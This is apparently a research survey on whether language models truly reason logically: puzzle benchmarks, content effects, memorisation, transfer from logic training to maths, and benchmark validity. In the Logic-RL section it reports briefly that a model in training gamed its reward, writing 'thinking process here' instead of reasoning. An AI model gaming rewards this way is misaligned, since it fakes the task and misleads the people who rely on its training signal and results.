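The name comes from the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence (knowledge of a language) and performance (the use of it). But under that distinction, people can know a rule and still make mistakes in applying it. Someone who understands "in front of" perfectly would probably still make mistakes with 1,024 names. A model that breaks the condition is therefore unreliable, but it may still know the rule.

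Jiang and Zhai acknowledge that the question also has a shortcut. It is always about the two people at the ends of the line, so a model that notices this needs only one sentence of the puzzle. If Amy is at one end and stands in front of Bob, she must be first. Failures could therefore come from missing or misreading that sentence in a long list rather than from poor multistep inference. A correct answer with 1,024 names also doesn't show that the model followed a chain of 1,023 comparisons.

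An earlier version of the test had a more obvious flaw. Each prompt begins with a list of everyone's names, and the program had printed the names in the same order as the line. After training on such problems, Qwen3.5-9B scored at least 99% at every size. When the researchers shuffled the list, its overall score on the original wording fell to 62.3%. Comparing matched versions had alerted them to a problem before they knew which feature the model was using.

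In a second experiment, eight models had to say whether a conclusion followed from rules about nonsense words. Each rule was written as "If a and b, then c" in one version and "c holds whenever a and b hold" in the other. Each model's average accuracy differed by at most two points between versions, but in 18% to 32% of the paired problems, one version was answered correctly and the other incorrectly. This experiment didn't repeat identical prompts as a control, so the wording may not have caused all of these changes.

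### More reasoning effort

GPT-5.4 has a setting for how much it reasons before answering. Jiang and Zhai tested four levels on the "in front of" problems, then tried a separate set with 2,048 names. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Effort | Original, 4–1,024 names | Reworded, 4–1,024 names | Original, 2,048 names | Reworded, 2,048 names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.1 | 82.6 | 67.0 | 67.5 |
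| Low | 97.7 | 96.9 | 64.5 | 53.0 |
| Medium | 99.4 | 98.8 | 85.0 | 61.5 |
| High | 99.9 | 99.4 | 94.0 | 65.0 |

With high effort, the model was nearly perfect up to 1,024 names. At 2,048 it scored 94% on one wording and 65% on the other, although it never ran out of space. Length may not be the only cause of the drop, because the method of rewording also changed. Up to 1,024 names, the reworded sentences all described one end of the line, while at 2,048 the program chose them at random from the whole line. Scattering them can make the task harder. Without reasoning, GPT-5.4 scored 74.9% on smaller problems with scattered rewordings, compared with 82.6% in the table.

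Some of the reworded items may also be faulty. The paper prints one full prompt, for eight people, which includes the sentence "Mark is behind Donna". The rest of the line requires Donna to be behind Mark, so the question as printed has no determinate answer. This may be a misprint, and the near-perfect scores on problems with up to 1,024 names suggest that such errors were rare at those sizes. The score on the reworded problems with 2,048 names was low, so it is not evidence that errors were rare there too.

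### Satisfiability problems told as stories

Es-sebbani, Marquer and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems*, tested seven open models on a simple kind of satisfiability problem in which every condition offers two alternatives, such as "either Ann is on the blue team or Ben is on the red team". The model must say whether all the conditions can hold together and, if so, give an assignment that works.

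Each condition amounts to two if-then rules. For example, "Ann is on the blue team or Ben is on the red team" means that if Ann is not on the blue team, Ben is on the red team, and if Ben is not on the red team, Ann is on the blue team. The conditions are impossible to satisfy together if and only if the rules lead from some statement to its negation and back again.

The researchers wrote the same problems in six fixed sentence patterns, on subjects such as teams, door locks and party guests. Accuracy was similar for all six. They then had a language model rewrite each condition as a short paragraph of a spy, heist or detective story, and accuracy fell by about 25 percentage points. To check that the paragraphs preserved the logic, a second step tried to recover the original condition from each one, and succeeded for 95.4% of them at the first attempt.

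This result is more relevant to extended argument than the ordering problems are, because essays rarely state their premises in a fixed pattern. It suggests that models can handle a set of conditions when each is easy to recognise but struggle when they first have to extract the conditions from prose. However, the stories were also longer, and some may have been ambiguous in ways the check missed, so the difficulty of extraction may not explain the whole 25-point difference.

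Shuffling the conditions changed accuracy on all four types of problem, raising it on one. Adding irrelevant conditions about other people lowered accuracy on three of the four. The researchers also repeated a set of 50 conditions with new names, which adds no logical work for a solver that notices the repetition. This was about as hard for the models as 100 different conditions.

A model could correctly answer yes or no without solving the problem. On one type of problem with 50 conditions, GPT-OSS-120B correctly said that every solvable problem had a solution, but gave a working assignment for only 8.3% of them. Answering yes to everything would earn full marks on the solvable problems, and Llama 3.3 70B said yes to 88.3% of the impossible ones.

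### Believable conclusions

Changing the subject matter can also change an answer. *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022) tests this with syllogisms, short arguments with two premises and a conclusion. Suppose all students read, and some people who read also write essays. It doesn't follow that some students write essays, since the essay writers might all be non-students. People often accept the argument anyway. If the second premise is instead that some people who read are professors, they are much less likely to conclude that some students are professors, although the argument has the same form.

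People reason more accurately when their beliefs point to the logically correct answer, which psychologists call a content effect. In an earlier experiment that Lampinen and colleagues describe, people accepted invalid syllogisms about 90% of the time when the conclusions were believable.

Lampinen and colleagues wrote new problems and gave them to people and to language models, including GPT-3.5 and several versions of Google's PaLM 2. On syllogisms, both people and models were more accurate when the conclusion's believability matched the argument's validity, mainly because they tended to call an argument valid whenever its conclusion was believable. Syllogisms that people found difficult also tended to be difficult for the models.

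The effect of content depended on the task. People and models usually answered correctly that seas are smaller than puddles when asked what follows if puddles are bigger than seas, even though they know that seas are bigger. The Wason selection task was much harder. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that a card with D on one side has 3 on the other. To test the rule, we need to turn over D and 7, but people tend to choose D and 3. The task becomes easier when the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21, and the cards show beer, soda, 25 and 16. Models generally did better than people on the Wason task, but their accuracy depended more on the rule's content.

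### Political arguments

*Assessing Reliability and Political Bias In LLMs' Judgements* (Gubelmann and Karray, 2025) tests whether language models can keep political sympathy apart from validity when they judge arguments. It uses pairs of arguments that differ only in which side they favour. One argument says that Nikki Haley is a Republican and Kamala Harris a Democrat, that every Republican is a superior politician to every Democrat, and that Haley is therefore superior to Harris. The other swaps the parties and the politicians. Replacing "superior" with "taller" in the general premise makes either argument invalid.

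Other arguments in the set support their conclusions without guaranteeing them, and are closer to ordinary political argument. In one, a speaker prefers Haley because the Republican party is more competent on the issues the speaker cares about most. A new fact about Haley's views could weaken this argument.

Gubelmann and Karray measured bias by subtracting how often a model wrongly rejected one side's arguments from how often it wrongly accepted them, then comparing the two sides. In English, the 16 model configurations favoured the left by an average of 6% with no worked examples in the prompt, and by 4% with 32 examples. GPT-4o showed almost no bias and, with 32 examples, correctly judged 97% of invalid and 99% of valid English arguments. In German, with Swiss politicians, the models showed no clear bias overall.

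Irrelevant detail misled models more than political content did. When the researchers inserted the sentence "the sun rises every day", models tended to call the argument invalid. With no worked examples, they recognised only about 20% of the valid arguments containing it, and with 32 examples about 60%. An extra premise can't make a deductively valid argument invalid, but the models treated deductive arguments much as they treated everyday ones, where an irrelevant premise could be considered a flaw.

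The researchers also replaced the politicians with chess and poker players. With no examples, the models favoured the chess players by 7%, about as much as they had favoured the left. The initial political bias may therefore be part of a wider tendency to prefer some groups. With 32 examples, the preference for chess players almost disappeared, but the political preference persisted in English.

### SemEval's attempt to separate form from content

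SemEval, an annual series of language-processing competitions, ran a task on content effects in 2026. Systems had to judge syllogisms with plausible or implausible conclusions, in English or in 12 languages, and in some subtasks also pick out the relevant premises. In one invalid but plausible example, the premises are that not all canines are fish and that no fish are mammals, and the conclusion is that every canine is a mammal.

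The English training set had 960 syllogisms, balanced for validity and plausibility, according to *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026). The scoring compared a system's accuracy on valid and invalid arguments, and on plausible and implausible ones. It averaged the differences into a content effect (CE), measured in percentage points, and reduced the accuracy score accordingly:

combined score = accuracy / (1 + ln(1 + CE))

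The best systems made few or no errors. Fu, He and colleagues (2026), in *YNJTC at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, report a perfect score of 100 on the English validity subtask. Their system extracts each syllogism's form, partly with a language model, and looks it up in a table of the 24 classically valid forms. The table contains only forms, so the plausibility of a syllogism's content can't affect this final step. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *dutirshlee at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, instead trained a 7-billion-parameter language model on examples that replaced real things with abstract placeholders, and it reached 96.34% accuracy.

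Kartáč, Onderková and colleagues (2026), in *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, measured how much a theorem prover contributed. On their validation set, a model with 4 billion parameters scored 84.2% by itself, with a content effect of 14.7. When the model only translated the sentences into logical formulas and the theorem prover judged them, accuracy rose to 95.8% and the content effect fell to 2.3. When the model had to judge the formulas itself, accuracy was 79.2% and the content effect 20.2. Translating the argument into formulas therefore didn't make this model ignore what the words meant.

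The ranking is less informative than it looks. The test for the English validity subtask had only 191 syllogisms, or about 48 in each combination of validity and plausibility. A few mistakes will rarely be spread evenly, so even an unbiased system will usually appear to have some content effect. If such a system is right with probability *a*, and each combination has *N* items, Kartáč and colleagues calculate that the average apparent effect is about

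200 × √(*a*(1 − *a*) / (π*N*))

At 98% accuracy, which means about four mistakes in the whole test, this comes to 2.3 points. The combined score is then about 45, compared with 100 for a perfect system. Only four submissions to this subtask showed a content effect too large for chance to readily explain.

Ten of the Kartáč team's 21 apparent errors on the validation set also came from wrong labels. One argument had the premises that all animals are flightless and all birds are animals, and the conclusion that no birds are not flightless. It is valid, but its label was "invalid". The organisers seem to have corrected this type of mistake in the final test.

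The competition showed that a well-designed system can judge a syllogism without being influenced by its plausibility. It is weaker evidence of how language models judge validity on their own, since several of the systems left that step to a table or a prover. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2026) adjusted models' internal representations to separate validity from plausibility, which reduced content effects and improved accuracy.

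### Memorised puzzles

A model may also solve a puzzle by remembering it. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, trained Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o-mini on knights-and-knaves puzzles, then tested them on slightly altered copies. Some copies changed only the language, for example by using uncommon names or reordering the statements. Others changed what one person said, which changed the solution. The copies with a new solution can reveal whether a model has stored the old solution, though they are not matched rewordings.

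The researchers defined a memorisation score as the share of all puzzles that a model solves in their original form but not consistently in their altered form:

memorisation score = accuracy × (1 − share of solved puzzles that it also solves when altered)

If a model solves 90 of 100 training puzzles but fails the altered copies of 50 of those, its score is 0.5. A high score doesn't prove memorisation by itself. A model that has memorised nothing but has a 70% chance of solving any puzzle would score 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Xie and colleagues therefore compared scores on training puzzles with scores on new ones, and generally found higher scores on the training puzzles.

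On training puzzles with eight people, the score was around 0.5 for several kinds of change. It was higher when the logic changed than when only the language did, which suggests that the models hadn't simply stored the exact words. Swapping the roles, so that knights lie and knaves tell the truth, reduced accuracy almost to zero. The models may have ignored the new definitions because knights usually tell the truth, which would make the drop partly a content effect.

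As training continued, the models memorised more puzzles but also solved more new ones, and training on puzzles with one number of people generally helped with puzzles involving other numbers. This happened even when the training data gave only the answers. Failure on an altered copy is therefore good evidence that a model's score on familiar puzzles is inflated, but not that it has learned nothing about solving them.

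### Do people's mistakes and extra effort explain the failures?

One reply to these experiments is that people fail such tests too. Lampinen and colleagues cite a study in which even academic mathematicians got less than half of the abstract card problems right. This is a good answer to the claim that being swayed by content proves a model can't reason at all, because the same argument would show that people can't reason either.

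It gives much less support to the claim that high scores show good general reasoning. A person or model that accepts every argument with a believable conclusion is a poor judge of arguments. People can also improve by taking more time. On the card task, those who spent longer were more accurate, though mainly when the rule was realistic.

More reasoning effort often helps models too. With high effort, GPT-5.4 made errors on 0.6% of the reworded ordering problems with up to 1,024 names, down from 17.4% with no reasoning effort. But at high effort it still used more reasoning tokens on the reworded problems, an average of 3,455, about 68% more than the 2,052 it used on the originals, which have the same logic.

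That extra work can exceed a model's token limit. With reasoning switched on and a limit of 24,000 tokens, Qwen3.5-27B was right on 99.6% of the reworded problems it finished, but on only 79.1% of all of them, because it often failed to finish. The models that Es-sebbani and colleagues tested did worse when problems were rewritten as stories, even though most were reasoning models. All were open models with at most 120 billion parameters, so it's uncertain whether a stronger model would lose as much accuracy when it has to find the logic in prose.

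## Training experiments: what practice on logic problems improves

Training experiments test more directly than benchmark scores whether a model uses the same ability on logic problems and other tasks. If logic problems exercise a general reasoning ability, practice on them should also raise scores on other tasks, an effect researchers call transfer. If practice raises only the score on the practised puzzle, the model has probably learned something specific to that puzzle.

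But a model may improve on a second task simply because it learned during training to give its answer in the required format, or to write more before answering.

### How models practise

In supervised training, a model learns to reproduce worked solutions. In reinforcement learning with checkable answers, it writes several attempts at each problem, a program marks them, and training makes the better attempts more likely. This method needs no worked solutions, but a program must be able to check the answers, so logic puzzles suit it well.

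In *Logic-RL*, Xie, Gao and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter model on fewer than 5,000 knights-and-knaves puzzles. A correct answer earned 2 points, a wrong one lost 1.5, and a missing or unreadable one lost 2. The model also gained a point for following the required format or lost one for breaking it. Under early versions of these rules, the model found ways to earn points without reasoning, such as writing "thinking process here" in place of its reasoning, so the researchers tightened the rules.

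Training raised the model's average accuracy from 19% to 89% on puzzles with two to eight people. On eight-person puzzles, which were larger than any in the training data, accuracy rose from 1% to 67%. The model had clearly learned a method that also worked on larger puzzles, at least of this type.

### Large gains in maths, small gains on other puzzles

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, compared training on four kinds of problem: maths, multiple-choice science, knights and knaves, and a mixture from the Enigmata puzzle suite. Each run used 5,000 problems of one kind and started from the same 4-billion-parameter base model, which had not yet had the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The researchers then tested every model on all four kinds, using MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, for maths and GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice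 questions, for science. The table shows the gains in percentage points.

| Practice | MATH500 | GPQA | Knights and knaves | Mixed puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Knights and knaves | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
| Mixed puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

Practice on knights and knaves raised the score on that puzzle from 21.1% to 97.7%. It also added 24 points on MATH500, but raised the score on the mixed puzzles only from 2.8% to 6.2%, slightly less than practice on maths did. The gain on MATH500 therefore probably doesn't reflect a general improvement in deductive ability, which should have helped more with the other logic puzzles.

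The 13-point gain on GPQA is no evidence of better scientific reasoning. The questions have four options, so guessing would earn 25%, but the untrained model scored only 8–11%, probably because it often failed to give a usable answer. After practice on knights and knaves puzzles, it scored 21.5%, which is still below chance.

### The activation explanation

All four kinds of practice raised the MATH500 score by 18 to 26 points. Yang and colleagues suggest that the base model's original training data already contained a great deal of maths, and that practice of any kind got the model to use what it had learned, an effect they call activation. On this account, practice on knights and knaves puzzles helped with maths for much the same reason that science questions did, and scores on other puzzles improved little because the original training data contained few of them.

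Another set of runs, with higher MATH500 scores overall, gives some support to this idea. A model that practised only maths scored 82.8%. One that practised knights and knaves first and maths second scored 82.9%, and one that began with mixed puzzles scored 79.7%. If logic practice had built a new ability useful in maths, we might expect some benefit to remain after the maths practice. However, the maths practice may have taught the same ability by itself, making the logic practice redundant.

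The explanation is still a hypothesis. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate the effects of earlier training data from those of shared knowledge or the training method. A useful control would reward the model only for answering in the right format. If MATH500 scores rose nearly as much, the logic in the puzzles could have contributed little.

In *SynLogic*, Liu, Fan and colleagues (2025) trained base models on dozens of puzzle types, including Sudoku and ciphers, without any maths problems. The table compares the trained models with the same base models before this training and with the developer's "instruct" versions, which had ordinary training in following instructions. AMC and AIME are American maths competitions, and all scores are percentages.

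| Model | MATH500 | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B base | 64.6 | 30.0 | 0.3 |
| 7B after puzzles | 71.8 | 55.0 | 10.0 |
| 7B instruct | 76.4 | 52.5 | 6.3 |
| 32B base | 68.6 | 45.0 | 4.5 |
| 32B after puzzles | 82.0 | 57.5 | 19.6 |
| 32B instruct | 82.2 | 57.5 | 10.0 |

The puzzle-trained models score much higher in maths than the base models, but most of that advantage disappears when they are compared with the instruct models, and the smaller one does worse on MATH500. Ordinary training might therefore have produced much of the same improvement. The exception is AIME 2024, where the larger puzzle-trained model scored almost twice as high as its instruct counterpart, though the test has only 30 problems and the difference is about three.

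In *Logic-RL*, Xie and colleagues started from an instruct model, which already knew how to answer questions. They report that training on logic puzzles improved its performance by 125% on AIME and 38% on AMC. These gains are relative, so a rise from 4% to 9% would count as a 125% improvement. The result is some evidence that puzzle practice can do more than teach a base model to answer questions. But the model also learned to write about four times as much on the puzzles, and longer reasoning could account for part of the gain.

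A newer and stronger model gained much less in maths. In *SAT-RL*, Sun and Meel (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model on SATBench puzzles, first with worked examples and then with reinforcement learning. The model learned to write programs that pass the constraints to a solver. Its score on AIME 2025 rose from 86.7% to 88.3%, or four more correct answers in 240 attempts. It solved 28 of the 30 problems at least once both before and after training. This fits the activation account, since a model that already uses its mathematical knowledge well has less to activate, but this model also had less room to improve.

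Accuracy on Enigmata rose from 33.9% to 59.9%, a much larger transfer to other puzzles than in the experiment by Yang and colleagues. This is probably partly because translating a puzzle for a solver works on many kinds of puzzle, whereas a method for knights and knaves does not. Enigmata also includes some knights-and-knaves and zebra puzzles, which are close to the SATBench training problems. Logic practice can therefore teach a widely useful technique, but translating for a solver works only when someone can state the problem as exact constraints.

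### From puzzles to olympiad problems

Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026) provide the strongest evidence that practice on puzzles helps with other tasks. In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on four kinds of grid puzzle and tested it on OlymMATH-Hard, a set of 100 difficult olympiad-style problems. The model had learned maths earlier, but the puzzle training contained none.

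The main measure was the share of problems that the model solved at least once in 32 tries. Some researchers argue that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. If so, training should raise the single-try score much more than the 32-try score. An increase in the 32-try score suggests that the model can now solve problems that were previously out of reach.

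The model was first trained to imitate correct puzzle solutions written by a stronger model from DeepSeek. It was then trained with reinforcement learning, either in the plain form or with a bonus for unusual reasoning. The last two rows of the table show these two alternatives, which both started from the model trained by imitation. Scores are percentages.

| Training | OlymMATH-Hard, 1 try | OlymMATH-Hard, 32 tries | AIME 2025, 1 try | AIME 2025, 32 tries |
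|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 16.0 | 9.4 | 34.0 |
| Imitation | 2.7 | 23.0 | 27.0 | 73.1 |
| Imitation, then plain practice | 2.8 | 29.0 | 29.6 | 75.4 |
| Imitation, then practice with bonus | 3.2 | 36.0 | 28.5 | 76.7 |

The rise from 16% to 36% on OlymMATH-Hard is too large to dismiss as chance, and it shows that puzzle training can do more than make a model's usual answer slightly more reliable. But the model still failed about 97% of the time on a single try. The bonus version solved 16 problems that the plain version did not, but only 24 of its 512 attempts at them were right.

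Nearly all the improvement on AIME 2025 came from imitation, which makes the cause harder to identify. The model was copying a stronger model's way of reasoning as well as practising puzzles, so imitating long solutions to another kind of problem might have helped just as much.

### Checking, guessing and backtracking

Maniparambil and colleagues wanted to know what the model had carried over from puzzles to maths. They split its chains of thought into short passages and trained a classifier to sort these into nine types, such as computing, checking, hypothesising (trying out a tentative claim) and backtracking (abandoning an approach and going back).

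Before training, the model's answers to the olympiad problems contained an average of 2.8 such passages, with almost no checking, hypothesising or backtracking. After imitating the puzzle solutions, the model used their style of reasoning on maths too. Its answers then averaged 19.6 such passages, including 4.0 of checking, 2.0 of hypothesising and 0.4 of backtracking.

Plain reinforcement learning then roughly doubled the model's longest unbroken run of setting up, computing and checking, from 3.2 passages to 6.6, while hypothesising fell by 70% and backtracking by 80%. The researchers' explanation is that, as the model got better at the training puzzles, its first approach was usually right and trying another rarely earned a reward. On a hard maths problem, the first approach is often wrong, so a model that seldom changes its approach is at a disadvantage.

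The bonus was meant to correct this. For each correct attempt, the researchers took the 100 tokens that the model from the imitation stage would have found least likely, and averaged how surprising they were. They then compared this average, *s*, with the mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ* for all the correct attempts at the same puzzle:

reward = usual reward + 0.1 × (*s* − *μ*)/*σ*

They limited the fraction to between −2 and 2 and gave no bonus to wrong attempts. Unusual but successful reasoning therefore earned slightly more than routine reasoning. Backtracking returned to its earlier level, and hypothesising recovered to about 60% of its earlier level.

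It is less certain that this is why the bonus version solved more problems. It solved 16 problems that the plain version missed, while the plain version solved nine that it missed. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 23% of the time. On those 16 problems, only three of the 24 successful attempts contained the patterns of hypothesising and backtracking that the researchers looked for, though these patterns were still about eight times as common in successes as in failures. The study also used only one base model and one family of training methods.

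Even so, the account fits the activation explanation quite well. Maniparambil and colleagues chose a model that already had a lot of mathematical knowledge, and they attribute its gains to searching and checking that knowledge better. Puzzle practice may teach habits that carry over to another subject without teaching the subject itself. Those habits could also be useful in argument, since a good writer tests a claim and drops it if it fails. But a writer often has to judge whether a claim has failed, without the rules that settle it in a puzzle.

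Ali and colleagues tried to train good reasoning steps more directly. During training, a solver checked each step, and the model earned a reward for steps that followed from the puzzle but were not already implied by its earlier steps. This reward discourages the valid but useless deductions that Saparov and He found in PrOntoQA proofs. The method raised accuracy by up to 15.4 points on ZebraLogic and 11.4 points on AR-LSAT, compared with the best method that rewarded only final answers. Readers of an essay also want each step to add something, but no solver can check this.

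### Synthetic deduction and ordinary language

Older research uses supervised training on generated arguments and comes closer to tests of ordinary language. In *Critical Thinking for Language Models*, Betz, Voigt and Richardson (2020) took inspiration from critical thinking courses, where students start with simple deduction exercises. They wrote templates for 71 valid forms of argument and filled them with subjects such as people, football clubs and shampoos. They then trained three versions of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, to complete the arguments.

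Some models saw only three basic forms:

- All F are G, and *a* is F, so *a* is G.
- All F are G, so anything that is not G is not F.
- All F are G, and all G are H, so all F are H.

Betz and colleagues also gave the models an argument of a different form: "Every philosopher is mortal. Hermes is not mortal. Therefore, Hermes..." After training on the three basic forms, the largest model correctly continued with "is not a philosopher" in all 100 trials, up from two before training. The smallest model got it right only twice after the same training, so the benefit seems to depend on how much language ability a model already has.

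The results were more mixed on forms that the models had not practised. They gave the right ending, including any "not", 60.3% of the time, up from 10.7% for the untrained model, but they also gave its exact opposite 16.9% of the time, up from 1.5%. When the subjects and sentence patterns were also new, they gave the right ending 45.8% of the time and its opposite 22.1% of the time. The models had learned something about the structure of arguments but were still unreliable with negation.

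Training also raised accuracy by 5 to 17 points on the GLUE diagnostics, a set of entailment problems written to test particular features of language. On SNLI, the two smaller models improved by up to 8 points, while the largest got worse. There was no sign of improvement on the Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task, where a model chooses an argument's unstated premise, or on LogiQA's exam questions.

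These last two tests are the closest to extended argument in any of the training experiments, so the lack of improvement matters, but it is weak evidence about current models. The largest version of GPT-2 tested had 762 million parameters, which is small by today's standards, and the best trained model of the time had reached only 35% on LogiQA, where chance is 25%. Both tests may have been too hard for GPT-2, whatever it had learned. Betz and colleagues didn't expect deduction exercises to be enough, and warned that "critical thinking involves more than deduction".

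Morishita, Morio and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Deductive Reasoning from Synthetic Corpus based on Formal Logic*, suspected that earlier exercises covered too few rules of inference. RuleTaker's proofs use only two, both for applying if-then statements. The researchers generated proofs from the basic rules of first-order logic, which together can derive every valid inference in that logic. A model trained on these proofs averaged 81.3% of proofs correct across six sets of synthetic problems, compared with 78.5% for a model trained on RuleTaker. Both models had a little practice on each set before the test.

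The advantage disappeared on EntailmentBank, where people wrote the proofs and the steps are looser than formal deductions. The table shows the percentage of proofs each model got completely right. The second task adds irrelevant facts, and the third uses facts found by search.

| Synthetic practice | Relevant facts only | Irrelevant facts added | Facts found by search |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.8 | 31.2 | 6.2 |
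| RuleTaker | 39.4 | 32.0 | 8.2 |
| Basic rules of logic | 39.2 | 32.6 | 8.3 |

Both kinds of practice helped a little, but knowing more logical rules made no clear difference. Reading real arguments also requires combining rules with common sense and judging whether a step is valid in its context. Morishita and colleagues suggest that models may need further training to do this.

*Enhancing Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Principled Synthetic Logic Corpus* (Morishita, Morio and colleagues, 2024) reports the broadest experiment. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 models on 100,000 generated proofs, using about 50 rules and a vocabulary of about 100,000 words. The problems included near misses, such as one that supplies F and the rule that F and G together imply H, but not G. The researchers then tested the models on 31 benchmarks, most of which fell into the five groups below. The table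 shows the 70-billion-parameter model's average scores alongside results for two older synthetic datasets.

| Practice | Logic | Maths | Coding | Entailment | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.4 | 60.0 | 46.2 | 73.7 | 67.7 |
| PARARULE-Plus | 57.7 | 59.8 | 49.2 | 73.5 | 67.6 |
| RuleTaker | 61.4 | 62.1 | 50.8 | 75.4 | 68.4 |
| New proofs | 66.1 | 63.3 | 52.4 | 76.1 | 68.5 |

Training on PARARULE-Plus, which has only a couple of rules, hardly changed the scores outside coding. The larger gains from the new proofs are therefore unlikely to come from extra training alone, and something in the content of the exercises seems to have mattered. Coding is a partial exception, since PARARULE-Plus produced about half the gain there that the new proofs did, without improving logic.

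The benefit was smaller on tests less related to logic. It was 8.7 points on logic tests, which included ReClor and LogiQA as well as formal deduction, but only 0.8 points on the "other" group of commonsense, reading comprehension and science questions. Practice could also make a model worse, because generated proofs are full of made-up facts that can displace what it knows about the world. Training the smaller Llama model on PARARULE-Plus without a method to limit such forgetting lowered its overall average from 47.9% to 43.5%.

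### Which outcomes the studies measured

The next table lists the main tests in these studies that go beyond puzzles and generated deduction problems.

| Study | Practice | Other outcomes measured |
|---|---|---|
| Betz and colleagues | Short valid arguments | Entailment, unstated premises, exam questions |
| Morishita and colleagues, 2023 | Generated proofs | Proofs written by people |
| Morishita and colleagues, 2024 | Generated proofs | Exam questions, entailment, maths, coding, reading, common sense, science |
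| Xie and colleagues | Knights and knaves | Competition maths |
| Liu and colleagues | Dozens of puzzle types | Competition maths |
| Yang and colleagues | Knights and knaves, mixed puzzles | Competition maths, science questions |
| Maniparambil and colleagues | Four grid puzzles | Competition maths |
| Sun and Meel | SATBench puzzles with a solver | Competition maths |
| Ali and colleagues | Logic problems with checked steps | Law-school exam questions |

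None of these studies trained a model on logic problems and then measured how well it followed, judged or wrote an extended argument. Sun and Meel say they have not yet explored open-ended reasoning in ordinary language. The studies usually measured performance in maths, probably because its answers are as easy to check as those of puzzles, but this also makes maths a poor substitute for argument.

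To fill this gap, researchers could give one copy of a model practice on logic and another copy the same amount of practice on, say, maths, then have readers compare the two models' essays and criticisms of arguments without knowing which model wrote which. Training a model directly on arguments would not show whether logic practice helps, even if the model improved.

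## Correlations between benchmark scores across models

Researchers can also look for a shared ability without training anything, by comparing the scores of many existing models. If logic puzzles and extended arguments draw on the same ability, the models that do best on one should usually do best on the other. But a correlation alone doesn't show that two tests measure the same thing, because larger size and better training can raise a model's scores on almost everything.

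### Convergent and discriminant validity

Reasoning ability is what psychologists call a construct, something researchers can't measure directly and have to infer from test scores. Two standard checks on construct validity use correlations. Convergent validity requires scores on tests of the same ability to correlate strongly, while discriminant validity requires scores on tests of different abilities to correlate less strongly.

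Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, uses maths as an example. Two maths benchmarks should rank models similarly. But if maths scores correlate just as strongly with scores on geography or history trivia, we have no grounds for saying that the maths benchmarks measure mathematical ability. They might only measure a general tendency to do well on benchmarks.

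Most of the results below compare the order of the models, using Spearman's rank correlation. If no models are tied, it is

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

where *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's ranks on the two tests. The result is 1 when the two orders are identical, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 when they are unrelated.

Benchmark makers often skip such checks. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53.4% of the papers gave evidence or reasons for thinking their benchmark was valid, 35.2% compared it with other benchmarks of similar abilities, and 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models. These percentages are approximate because two reviewers assessing the same paper agreed only moderately.

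Bean and colleagues also use GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, as an example. They consider it a generally valid test of school maths, but want a clearer explanation when people treat it as a test of logical reasoning. Logic puzzles raise the same question of whether results on one kind of problem can be extended to reasoning in general.

### Reasoning tests and knowledge tests rank models alike

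In the broadest check so far, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 capability and safety benchmarks. The models ranged from one with half a billion parameters to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-flash. The researchers labelled each benchmark with the concept it was supposed to measure, such as reasoning, knowledge or bias. They then excluded four saturated benchmarks and four on which a model's rank seemed to depend on whether it answered in the right format, which left 48.

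The reasoning tests passed the convergent check because they ranked the models in much the same order. But the knowledge tests also ranked the models in much that order, so the reasoning tests failed the discriminant check. Excluding summarisation, the average correlation between capability tests with the same label equalled the average between tests with different labels to two decimal places. Among models released before October 2024, and among later ones, the two averages differed by at most about 0.01.

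The result is less informative about logic than it first appears, because only two of the eight reasoning tests were mainly about deduction: AR-LSAT, which uses law-school logic games, and the ordinary-language version of Synthetic Reasoning. The others covered maths, common sense, legal support and database records. The eight tests may have little in common except that they all draw on a model's general ability.

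Desai and colleagues excluded four tests because of formatting, including three more related to logic. One was bAbI, a set of questions about very short stories. The prompt required a one-word answer, but 52 of the 1,000 questions needed a two-step route, such as "west north". A model that followed the prompt would get these questions wrong, and 47 of the models scored zero on all 52.

On AR-LSAT, the models also couldn't write out a chain of thought, because the prompt told them to reply only with a letter and the researchers limited multiple-choice answers to five tokens. A logic game usually takes several steps to solve, so these scores probably measure how well models answer immediately more than how well they reason when they can work through the steps in writing.

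### Checking individual answers

Total scores can hide differences, so Desai and colleagues also compared answers to individual questions on 37 of the benchmarks. They used a simple model from educational testing, which gives each language model an ability, *θ*, and each question a difficulty, *b*:

probability of a right answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*θ* − *b*)))

A language model has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly if its ability equals the question's difficulty, and a 73% chance if its ability is one unit higher.

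For each pair of benchmarks, the researchers hid 20% of the answers and tried to predict which were right. They did this once assuming a single ability for both benchmarks and once assuming a separate ability for each. If the benchmarks measure different things, the predictions should be noticeably better with separate abilities.

The quality of the predictions is measured by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received a higher predicted probability of being right than a randomly chosen wrong answer. Random predictions score 0.5 and perfect ones score 1. The table shows the average gain in AUC from using separate abilities.

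| Pair of benchmarks | Gain from separate abilities |
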